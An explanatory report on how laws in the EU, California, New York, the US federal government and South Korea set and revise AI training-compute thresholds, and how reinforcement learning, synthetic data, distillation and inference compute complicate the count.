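# How laws revise the way AI training compute is counted

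## What a compute-counting rule contains and who can change it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Since 2023, governments in the United States, the European Union and South Korea have used this total to decide which models' developers have extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting to a public authority. The duties apply when a model's training compute passes a threshold, which is 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in the American and Korean rules. Training methods change faster than statutes, so most of these rules also give someone the power to revise the threshold or the way of counting, though who holds that power varies a good deal.

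### What the rules count

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one basic step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A threshold in FLOP is a total, like the distance a car has driven, whereas chip makers advertise speed, in FLOP per second. People often confuse the two. *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Eichen), an otherwise detailed guide, gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", a speed that would describe a very large computer, not a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running for a week to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25, and ten times as many to reach 10^26.

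Training happens in stages. During pre-training, which has traditionally used nearly all the compute, the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller, more specialised data. They also apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the model towards the better ones. Once the model is on the market, each answer it gives uses a very small amount of inference compute. For a popular system, the sum can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. None of the thresholds discussed here covers inference compute used to answer users.

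They vary in what they cover before that point, and there is no agreed standard. When researchers quote a model's training compute, they usually mean only the final pre-training run, not the earlier test runs or the later fine-tuning and RL.

### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators worry about what a model can do, but nobody can test that before the model exists. Compute became the stand-in because it had tracked ability reasonably well. Researchers had found mathematical relations, known as scaling laws, in which a model's loss (the amount of error in its predictions) falls smoothly as training compute grows. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Jumps like this are a good reason to monitor the largest models, but also a reason to doubt that danger begins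 at any particular round number.

The administrative advantages probably mattered as much. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the dataset, so a duty can apply before anyone has built a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler argue that a company that rents out chips can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, cites a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, which put the cost of a 10^25 training run at $7–10 million and a 10^26 run at $70–100 million.

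Compute is still a crude measure of risk, as its defenders admit. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use it only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should bring scrutiny, and tests of the model itself should then determine which precautions it needs. They were answering the researcher Sara Hooker, who had argued in 2024 that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete. An experiment that Harned describes gives her argument some support. Researchers combined six openly available models, each trained with less than 10^26 operations, and the combination beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a benchmark. It is unclear how the thresholds apply to such a combination.

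Algorithms also improve. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, a model that needs 10^26 training operations to reach some ability today would need only 10^25 in about two and a half years, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would no longer cover it.

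That would suggest lowering thresholds over time, but there are also reasons to raise them. Experience may show that models just above the threshold do little harm. Cheaper chips and better algorithms also let less wealthy developers train models that cross it, and each additional developer adds to the cost of oversight. Whoever can revise a threshold therefore has to decide whether to raise or lower it, and the evidence does not settle that in advance.

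### The four parts of a rule

A compute rule has four parts: the threshold, the list of operations counted, the method for estimating their total, and the duties that apply once a model crosses the threshold. The list and the method together make up the counting rule. Lawmakers can change any of the four parts without changing the others, and news reports about a government "changing the threshold" often don't make clear which part is changing.

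California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how a law can let an agency change the compute threshold alone. In the version that a California Assembly analysis describes, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. From 2027, a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have set the number of operations. The division could not have changed the $100 million condition, which was written into the bill.

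The list of training activities that count toward the total matters most for models close to the threshold. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and, leaving aside a small robotics model, no more than about 14% in any case they knew of. Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, however, the total includes the activities that improve a model before its release, including "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". A model with 9 × 10^24 operations of pre-training is below the EU threshold of 10^25 if only pre-training counts, but adding 14% for fine-tuning brings it to about 1.03 × 10^25, which puts it above the threshold without any change to the threshold itself. Training that relies heavily on reinforcement learning has since made the choice of list matter far more than it did in 2024.

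Even where everybody agrees on the list, the total remains an estimate. A developer can work from the model's design. For the usual kind of language model, training takes roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable values inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Alternatively, the developer can work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their rated speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. Suppose 10,000 A100 chips run for 90 days. At full rated speed they would perform 2.4 × 10^25 operations. If the developer puts the share at 40%, the total is 9.7 × 10^24 and the model is under the EU threshold. At 45% it is 1.09 × 10^25 and the model is over. A regulator that prescribed one method, or one percentage, would push models across the line without touching the threshold, the list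 or the duties. Heim and Koessler thought the exact details of the method were not critical, since training compute was growing fourfold a year. That is fair for a model far above or below the line and not much comfort to the developer of one that sits next to it.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, keeps the 10^26 threshold of its predecessor, SB 1047, but replaces nearly all the duties attached to it. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a covered model down completely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the new duties as publishing a safety framework and transparency reports, and reporting critical incidents.

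### Where each part can stand

A statute binds everyone, including the courts, and only the legislature can change it unless the statute delegates part of that power. SB 53 itself sets both the compute threshold and the types of training that count toward it. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. No California agency can remove reinforcement learning from that list on its own authority.

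The EU put its compute threshold in Article 51(2) of the AI Act, but put the list of activities that count toward it in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty by itself. A developer who disputes whether an activity counts is therefore arguing about an explanation in the EU, but about the operative text in California. Only the European Parliament and the Council, legislating together, could replace the recital.

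The EU legislature provided a shorter route for changing the threshold number. Article 51(3) directs the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend it "when necessary" by delegated act, a binding measure that changes non-essential parts of a law and that either Parliament or Council can block. On 27 July 2026, the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page still set the threshold at 10^25 and showed no change to the article from the Digital Omnibus, the EU's recent package of amendments to the Act.

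In the United States the nearest equivalent is an agency rule, which binds companies as long as the agency stays within the powers the legislature gave it. An executive order, which is a president's instruction to the executive branch, is more fragile because the next president can withdraw it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, share the results of safety tests and report how they protected the model from theft. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

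Guidelines are the easiest text to change and carry the least weight in court. An authority uses them to explain how it interprets the law, and it can rewrite them without a legislature's approval, but judges can interpret the law differently. Developers mostly follow the guidelines anyway, because the same authority decides whom to investigate. Estimation methods tend to be set out in guidelines, which seems sensible for technical detail that quickly goes out of date.

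### South Korea leaves the number to a decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree. Article 32 covers AI systems whose cumulative training computation is "equal to or greater than the standard prescribed by Presidential Decree" (translation reproduced in Park (2026), *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*). Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The threshold, 10^26, is in Article 24 of the Enforcement Decree. To change it, the ministry drafts an amendment, the cabinet deliberates on it and the President issues it, without a vote in the National Assembly.

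The other parts of the rule are in instruments that rank below the decree. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a hierarchy of Act, Decree, Notices and Guidelines in the drafts of September 2025. Ministerial notices set out how developers carry out their duties. Non-binding guidelines offer several ways to measure cumulative compute, including theoretical estimation and hardware logs. The ministry can therefore change the estimation method without amending the decree.

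This arrangement is quick. The ministry opened the draft decree to 40 days of public comment on 12 November 2025, as Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reported, and the decree was in force ten weeks later. An amendment on other matters followed the same process. The ministry gave notice of it on 21 May 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), and it was due to take effect on 21 July. A new compute number could presumably be adopted as quickly.

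Legislatures can also change statutes quickly when they want to. The article list of the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) records two changes to the Act itself within a year of its promulgation in January 2025. The main advantage of the decree is that the ministry can change it without a legislative majority.

It also gave the ministry room to add conditions to the compute threshold. Article 32 mentions only an amount of computation, but the decree also requires that the system use state-of-the-art technology and that its risks be capable of broad and significant effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Eichen reads the three conditions as cumulative, so a model can exceed 10^26 and still carry no safety duty under this article. A Korean court could fairly be asked whether the Act allows the decree to narrow its reach this way. Park finds that the ministry went much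 further elsewhere in the Act, using rulemaking to change whom the law protects, while its adjustments for the most powerful models were modest. The added conditions have had little practical effect so far, since by Park's account no Korean model reaches 10^26 and probably only a few American ones do.

### Who holds the pen elsewhere

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets its compute threshold by statute, as California does. The bill paired that threshold with a dollar threshold, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasted this approach with the text of California's bill at the time.

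| Law | Number of operations | Where the number is written | Who may revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Article 51(2) of the Act | The Commission, by delegated act, unless Parliament or Council objects; Parliament and Council, by amending the Act |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The statute's definition of a frontier model | The state legislature; a yearly agency review can only recommend changes |
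| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | The statute's definition of a frontier model | The state legislature |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked 20 January 2025) | More than 10^26 | Section 4.2(b) of the order | While in force: the Secretary of Commerce, by setting new technical conditions; the President, by a new order |

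## How reinforcement learning and synthetic data change the count

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens estimates the compute used in pre-training. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because much of the compute there goes to running the model and only part to adjusting it. A model can fall above or below a legal threshold depending on whether the law counts both.

### Where the operations go

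Pre-training processes every token in the dataset the same way. The model predicts the next token, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). The training software then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, so that it can adjust the parameters. This takes about four more operations per parameter, which gives the six in the formula.

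RL has more steps. First, the model writes its attempts, called rollouts. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, the model answers a question several times, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The model doesn't change at this stage, so the only compute used is for running it, about 2 × parameters × tokens generated.

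Developers then score the rollouts. A short program can check a sum or test code using almost no compute. For tasks without a clear right answer, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to grade each rollout. Grading takes about 2 × the reward model's parameters × the tokens it processes, in operations. Finally, the training software updates the original model on the rollouts it keeps. This takes 6 × the original model's parameters × the tokens kept, the same rate as in pre-training.

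Generating a token takes a third as much compute as using one for an update. If the developer trains on fewer than a third of the tokens it generates, generation takes more compute than the updates do.

Generating training data sometimes takes far more compute than learning from it. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself. The program used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from that move afterwards. A rule that counted only the learning updates would miss 99.8% of the compute.

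### A model just under the EU threshold

Suppose a model has 10^11 parameters and is dense, meaning it uses all of them for every token. Pre-training it on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. During RL, the model generates 5 × 10^12 tokens of rollouts, which takes 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP. Training on a fifth of those tokens adds 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

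| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | EU threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| Pre-training and RL updates | 9.6 × 10^24 | Below |
| The same, plus generating the rollouts kept | 9.8 × 10^24 | Below |
| The same, plus generating the discarded rollouts | 1.06 × 10^25 | Above |
| The same, plus a scoring model of equal size that reads every rollout | 1.16 × 10^25 | Above |

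The result depends on whether discarded rollouts count. A developer could argue that they don't, since the software never trained on them, but that argument is weak for GRPO. GRPO grades each attempt relative to the others on the same question, so a failed attempt still affects what the model learns from a successful one.

Estimating compute from the hardware can also introduce error, because chips run further below their rated speed in RL than in pre-training. The gap arises because generating text uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used for AI, assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their rated speed in pre-training and 5–20% in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer who applied the pre-training percentage to RL would double the RL total, from 1.6 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^24 in this example.

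### Operations that are hard to classify

Some operations, such as rollouts, help to make a model but don't clearly belong to its training. A better counting rule can fix this problem, but not two others that are often discussed with it. Capability may rise faster than the count, and people can use inference compute to add capability after training has ended.

*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), by Epoch AI with contributors from Google DeepMind, lists three kinds of work that compute rules tend to miss: generating synthetic data, building reward models, and distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher".

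Synthetic data is text or other material that one model produces for training another. For Microsoft's phi-4, producing it with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act explicitly includes synthetic data generation, while President Biden's executive order did not. The compute required depends on the size of the model that writes the data, not the size of the model being trained. Suppose that in the example above, a generator with 10^12 parameters wrote 10^12 of the pre-training tokens. Writing them took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts the trained model over the EU threshold before any RL. If the generator belongs to another company that sells access over the internet, the developer may not know its size or how long its chips ran.

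It's also unclear what counts as synthetic data. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used models to create whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading criteria. Others use models to filter existing data or add worked steps to maths problems. All of this takes compute, and a phrase like "synthetic data generation" doesn't clearly cover it.

Erben and colleagues propose counting an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on that model's current state. Rollouts would count because the model being trained generates them, but a reusable synthetic dataset would not, because another developer could train on it just as well. The test is sensible and an engineer could apply it, but it conflicts with Recital 111, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. The Commission has since issued guidelines on what the EU's count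 includes.

Under the study's proposal, developers would also not have to track small items in detail, as long as these total less than 20% of the compute and the regulator doesn't ask for them. In the worked example, RL with all its rollouts is 15% of the total, so the developer could leave it out and stay under the threshold. Including the scoring model raises the share to 22% and the exemption no longer applies, so someone has to decide which items to group together before the exemption can work.

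*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The concern is that a developer could avoid a threshold by heavily fine-tuning a model below it instead of training a larger one from scratch. Biden's order left it unclear whether that fine-tuning would count, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have counted it only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations. The result under the 15% rule also depends on whether rollouts are included. In the worked example, the RL updates alone are 7% of pre-training compute and would not count, but with the rollouts the figure is 18% and everything would count.

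The 15% comes from a scaling law for pre-training, under which 14.4% more compute reduces a model's error by 2%, about the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from random variation. This basis is reasonable if fine-tuning behaves like a little more pre-training. RL for reasoning does not, as the next figures show, so a 15% threshold probably misses the kind of post-training that matters most now.

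Distillation offers a more tempting loophole. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's ability using only 3% of the teacher's training compute. A company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student model that stays below. Pistillo and Villalobos call the unreleased model an "incognito" teacher. They suggest either placing the student under the stricter duties whenever its teacher crossed the threshold, or allowing for a saving of up to ten times when counting the student's compute.

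The tenfold figure is shaky because it comes partly from how much smaller students are than their teachers, and partly from game-playing agents that learned from earlier agents in about a tenth of the steps. In another cited experiment, the best distilled language models saved 60% of the compute, a factor of 2.5. A regulator could avoid estimating the saving by applying the duties to every student of a large teacher, but it would need to know about teachers that were never released. More narrowly, Erben and colleagues would count the compute a teacher uses to produce lessons for the student, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

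### How much compute goes to RL

Most figures for RL's share of training compute are outside estimates. According to Epoch AI, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of the total when the EU drafted the AI Act. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI's reasoning model o1, from late 2024, still fitted that pattern, with RL using less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. But OpenAI has not published the number, and it isn't certain that o1 started from GPT-4o.

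The estimates for DeepSeek have a better basis because, as Erben and colleagues noted in 2025, it was the only maker of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training. They estimated that post-training took about 20% of R1's compute budget. Epoch AI estimates that RL for R1-Zero, a companion model, used one-fifth as much compute as pre-training.

RL's share of training compute then jumped. xAI reportedly used roughly as much compute for RL as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4 in 2025, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI. Ord puts post-training compute at about 10^26 FLOP. If that is right, RL alone brought the model to about the level of California's threshold. If xAI kept a fifth of the rollouts, as in the worked example, a rule that counted pre-training and updates but not rollout generation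 would miss about 31% of the total.

The clearest disclosure by a company concerns a more specialised model. Cursor, which makes programming software, said that it used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 than on pre-training the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Cursor did not give an amount in FLOP. Digital Applied concludes that post-training now exceeds pre-training at the leading labs generally, but one coding model is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who write for SemiAnalysis, offer vaguer support, describing the labs as intensely focused on increasing RL compute. An earlier SemiAnalysis article had described RL spending as generally small compared with pre-training.

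Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. That tenfold rate can't have lasted long. If RL starts with a tenth of the compute used for pre-training, a single tenfold increase brings it level, and after that it can't grow much faster than the company's total supply of chips. The share of training compute that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now use for RL is not public.

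### Capability that rises faster than the count

Even a law that counted every operation correctly would treat a FLOP of RL as equal to a FLOP of pre-training, although in 2024 and 2025 a FLOP of RL improved models far more. Epoch AI estimates that o1 used under 10% more training compute than GPT-4o. At its highest setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks that spending the extra compute on further pre-training would have made almost no difference.

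The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of RL, because o1 also thinks for longer before it answers, which uses more inference compute. R1-Zero allows a cleaner comparison of performance before and after RL. It scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when its RL began and 71% after 8,000 steps, though it also learned to write longer answers during training.

More recent data also suggest that much of the gain in capability comes after pre-training. In November 2026 OpenAI published how well its base models (the models before any post-training) predict text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, with much of the gain coming from RL. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads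 the same data as showing little pre-training progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. On that reading, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the effect across companies by comparing 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, whose base versions predicted text equally well. The newer models still gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best open models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of that gain (the uncertainty runs from 35% to 75%) came from outside pre-training. However, Ivanov held the quality of pre-training fixed, not total compute, so some of the gain may have come from RL that used a lot of compute, which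 a full count would include. That possibility weakens the result as evidence against compute thresholds.

Pre-training has become more efficient as well. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed to reach the same ability by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, so the exact factors may not hold for large models.

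In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord argues that RL is a poor use of compute. On a long task, the model might write a million tokens and then learn only whether it passed or failed, which is at most one bit of information. Pre-training gives the model something to learn at every token, so Ord estimates that RL on such tasks yields about a millionth as much information per FLOP. By Ord's account, Grok 4's enormous RL run did not improve its performance much, which fits this view. Epoch AI replied that the data on how RL scales are thin and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

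These positions are partly compatible. A modest first round of RL can teach a model to use what it already knows, and this takes little compute. Teaching it long and difficult tasks afterwards may take a great deal. How much a FLOP adds to a model's capabilities therefore depends on when and how the developer uses it, and no one has a reliable way to convert between these uses that regulators could write into a counting rule.

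Epoch AI accepts that periodically lowering the threshold can account for more efficient pre-training. A new training method is harder to account for, because its effect on capability is unknown when it arrives and may depend on the other methods the developer uses with it.

### Capability bought after training

A developer or a user can also improve a finished model's performance by using more compute to answer each question, known as inference compute. When OpenAI announced o1, the company showed that the model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics test rose both with more RL and with more compute per answer. Ord cites research suggesting that increasing inference compute tenfold can improve results as much as increasing pre-training compute by a factor of three to ten. The benefit often levels off after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

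Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well under every threshold, might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference compute. This assumes that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth a nearly sixfold increase in training compute across the whole range. Pistillo and Villalobos give a less favourable rate for large increases. In mathematics and coding, cutting training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 without losing performance takes roughly 100,000 to a million times more inference compute. Ord's example is possible but somewhat optimistic.

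It would also be costly, since the user pays for the extra work on every question. This limits ordinary business use, but it matters less to somebody who wants a few answers very badly. Ord gives the example of someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons.

No training count can include inference compute, because it is used after the developer adds up the total, and the amount varies by user. Pistillo and Villalobos nevertheless recommend that regulators take inference into account when they calculate thresholds. One option Ord outlines is to keep a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and add a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training prepares them to reason at length. This would cover more of the models that warrant regulation, but Ord concedes that it would sacrifice some of the clarity that makes compute thresholds useful. The EU's Code of Practice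 for general-purpose AI requires developers to consider inference compute later, when they assess a model's risks.

Tools can also make a model more capable without additional training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, a product in which Anthropic connects its Claude model to external tools and databases, making it a much more capable programmer.

Ord does not think this is a reason to abandon thresholds. Large models also gain from extra inference, so the most capable systems are still likely to be the ones that took the most compute to build. But compute would become a less reliable guide to what a model below the threshold can do.

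The line between training and use is a little artificial. As Ord reads the EU's AI Act, inference that a developer runs to produce training data counts toward the training compute of the new model. Reports suggest that OpenAI made training data for o3 with many runs of o1. Those runs would count toward o3's total, but they would not count if o1 had been answering customers. It is less clear whether inference counts when a company first sells the answers and later trains on them.

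### Pre-training sped up again in 2026

Much of the worry about compute thresholds rested on a belief that scaling up pre-training would bring little further progress. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, uses "pretraining frontier" to mean the most that developers can achieve by scaling up pre-training alone. In January 2025 there were good reasons to think that developers were close to that limit. Leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, and several researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Caputo expected progress to shift to reasoning and other methods, which would let more companies build leading models and make laws designed around pre-training less effective. The AI Act would capture the new sources of capability only if regulators stretched the meaning of "cumulative" compute "quite far".

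Counting reinforcement learning compute requires a less strained reading of the law, because Recital 111 is worded broadly. The 2026 figures are inconsistent with the forecast about pre-training, although it looked right for most of 2025.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token, so a lower number means better prediction. The test material was code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about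 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

If OpenAI achieved this by using more compute, the count rose along with the capability, which is good news for compute thresholds. If its researchers found more efficient methods, capability again grew faster than the count. We can't tell which happened from the published chart, because it plots the models by date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as confirmation that pre-training never stopped improving, but would like to see the same plot against training FLOP. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a mixture of the two, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used the compute it had built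 up in the meantime. If so, the jump was partly a one-off.

The measurement is open to doubt. The test set is small, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. Another objection is that recent models do better on the test, which is made of code, because they train on more code. But Ivanov found that measuring perplexity on code, web pages or miscellaneous text made little difference, at least for open models.

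It is more puzzling that two indices of overall capability show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's perplexity data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a note about this discrepancy that METR published on 5 December 2026. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, better prediction would not translate directly into better answers from a model that reasons at length.

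The indices did speed up earlier, around the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures but could not separate the effect of heavier RL from that of more inference compute, because both arrived within the same few months. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic only in late 2025, and asks whether large-scale RL reached Anthropic later. If so, RL still better explains much of the recent gain in capability, and the 2026 improvement in pre-training adds to RL's contribution.

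Pachocki wants AI companies to use perplexity to set common limits on how far they go before their safety work catches up. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's loss curve but pointing out that the measure does not depend on RL. Lorica summarises Anthropic's concern as being that a limit on pre-training would give labs a reason to get more out of RL instead. A legal threshold that counted only pre-training compute would give them the same reason.

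## The European Commission's delegated acts

Four provisions of the EU's AI Act allow the European Commission to change rules about training compute by delegated act, without a new law from Parliament and the Council. The Commission can certainly change the threshold of 10^25 operations. It is an open legal question whether it can also change what developers count towards that threshold, and the question is important because of reinforcement learning.

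A new compute threshold applies to every model. Suppose one model took 1.06 × 10^25 operations of pre-training, while another took 9 × 10^24 of pre-training and 1.6 × 10^24 of RL. The totals are equal, so no threshold on the total can separate them, even if the Commission has good evidence that the model with more RL is more capable. To treat them differently, the Commission would have to change the counting rule or add another test.

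### The four powers

| Provision | What the Commission may change | Trigger | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 51(3) | The thresholds for the systemic-risk category, and the benchmarks and indicators that go with them | Technological developments, "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art | "shall adopt" |
| Article 52(4) | The criteria in Annex XIII for designating single models | None | "is empowered" |
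| Article 53(5) | Methods for measuring and calculating what developers document under Annex XI | None, but the aim must be to make compliance with Annex XI easier | "is empowered" |
| Article 53(6) | The lists of required information in Annexes XI and XII | Technological developments | "is empowered" |

Only Article 51(3) gives the Commission power over the threshold itself. The AI Act Service Desk text lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware is a weaker one because it makes each operation cheaper without making the model learn more from it. In *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's website, the legislature called 10^25 an "initial threshold" and expected the Commission to adjust it over time.

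The same provision lets the Commission supplement benchmarks and indicators, which measure what a model can do more directly than compute does. These could matter more than the compute threshold, because a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", and exceeding 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it does. If the Commission set a benchmark, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could qualify by passing it. Its developer would then have two weeks to notify the Commission, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page.

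Under Article 52(4), the Commission can decide that a particular model falls under the stricter duties, which is called designation. The criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the amount of training compute. The Commission may amend the annex by "specifying and updating" these criteria, so here, at least, it can clearly revise how it considers compute. For example, it could add that RL compute deserves separate attention. The change would affect only designation decisions, and the presumption at 10^25 would work as before.

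Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the computational resources used for training, for example in FLOP, and the model's energy consumption, according to the copy of Annex XI on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under Article 53(5), the European Commission may adopt delegated acts to "detail measurement and calculation methodologies" for these figures, as its *Article 53* page puts it. It could prescribe how developers estimate the share of a chip's rated speed that they actually reached, which can decide borderline cases. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the limits of estimates from hardware and from parameters, and the need for standard methods.

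Under Article 53(6), the Commission can change the documentation lists, including Annex XII, which covers what developers tell companies that build products on their models. The Commission could require developers to report compute separately for pre-training, RL updates, rollouts and synthetic data. This would not move any model over the threshold, but the Commission would learn how much compute each company uses for RL, which the leading labs do not publish. It would need that information for almost any sensible revision of the count.

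Companies can't negotiate these changes through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers may follow to show compliance. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, excludes the classification thresholds from the Code and mentions delegated acts as one of the proper routes for such changes.

### What only the legislature can decide

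Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) limits what EU laws can delegate to the Commission. A law may let the Commission supplement or amend its non-essential elements, but must explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. Only the legislature can decide the essential elements. The treaty doesn't define "essential", so the Court of Justice has had to define it.

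*Parliament v Council* (C-355/10), from 2012, is the EU Court of Justice's leading judgment on which elements of a law are too essential to delegate. The Council had the power to add to the EU's border code and used it to adopt rules for patrols at sea. The rules let border guards stop and search ships and detain the people on board. The Court annulled them because they required political choices between conflicting interests and interfered with fundamental rights seriously enough to need the legislature's involvement. It also held that whether an element is essential depends on objective factors that judges can review, so a legislature can't make an essential element delegable by calling it a detail. The case arose under an older procedure, but the Court has since applied the same test to delegated acts.

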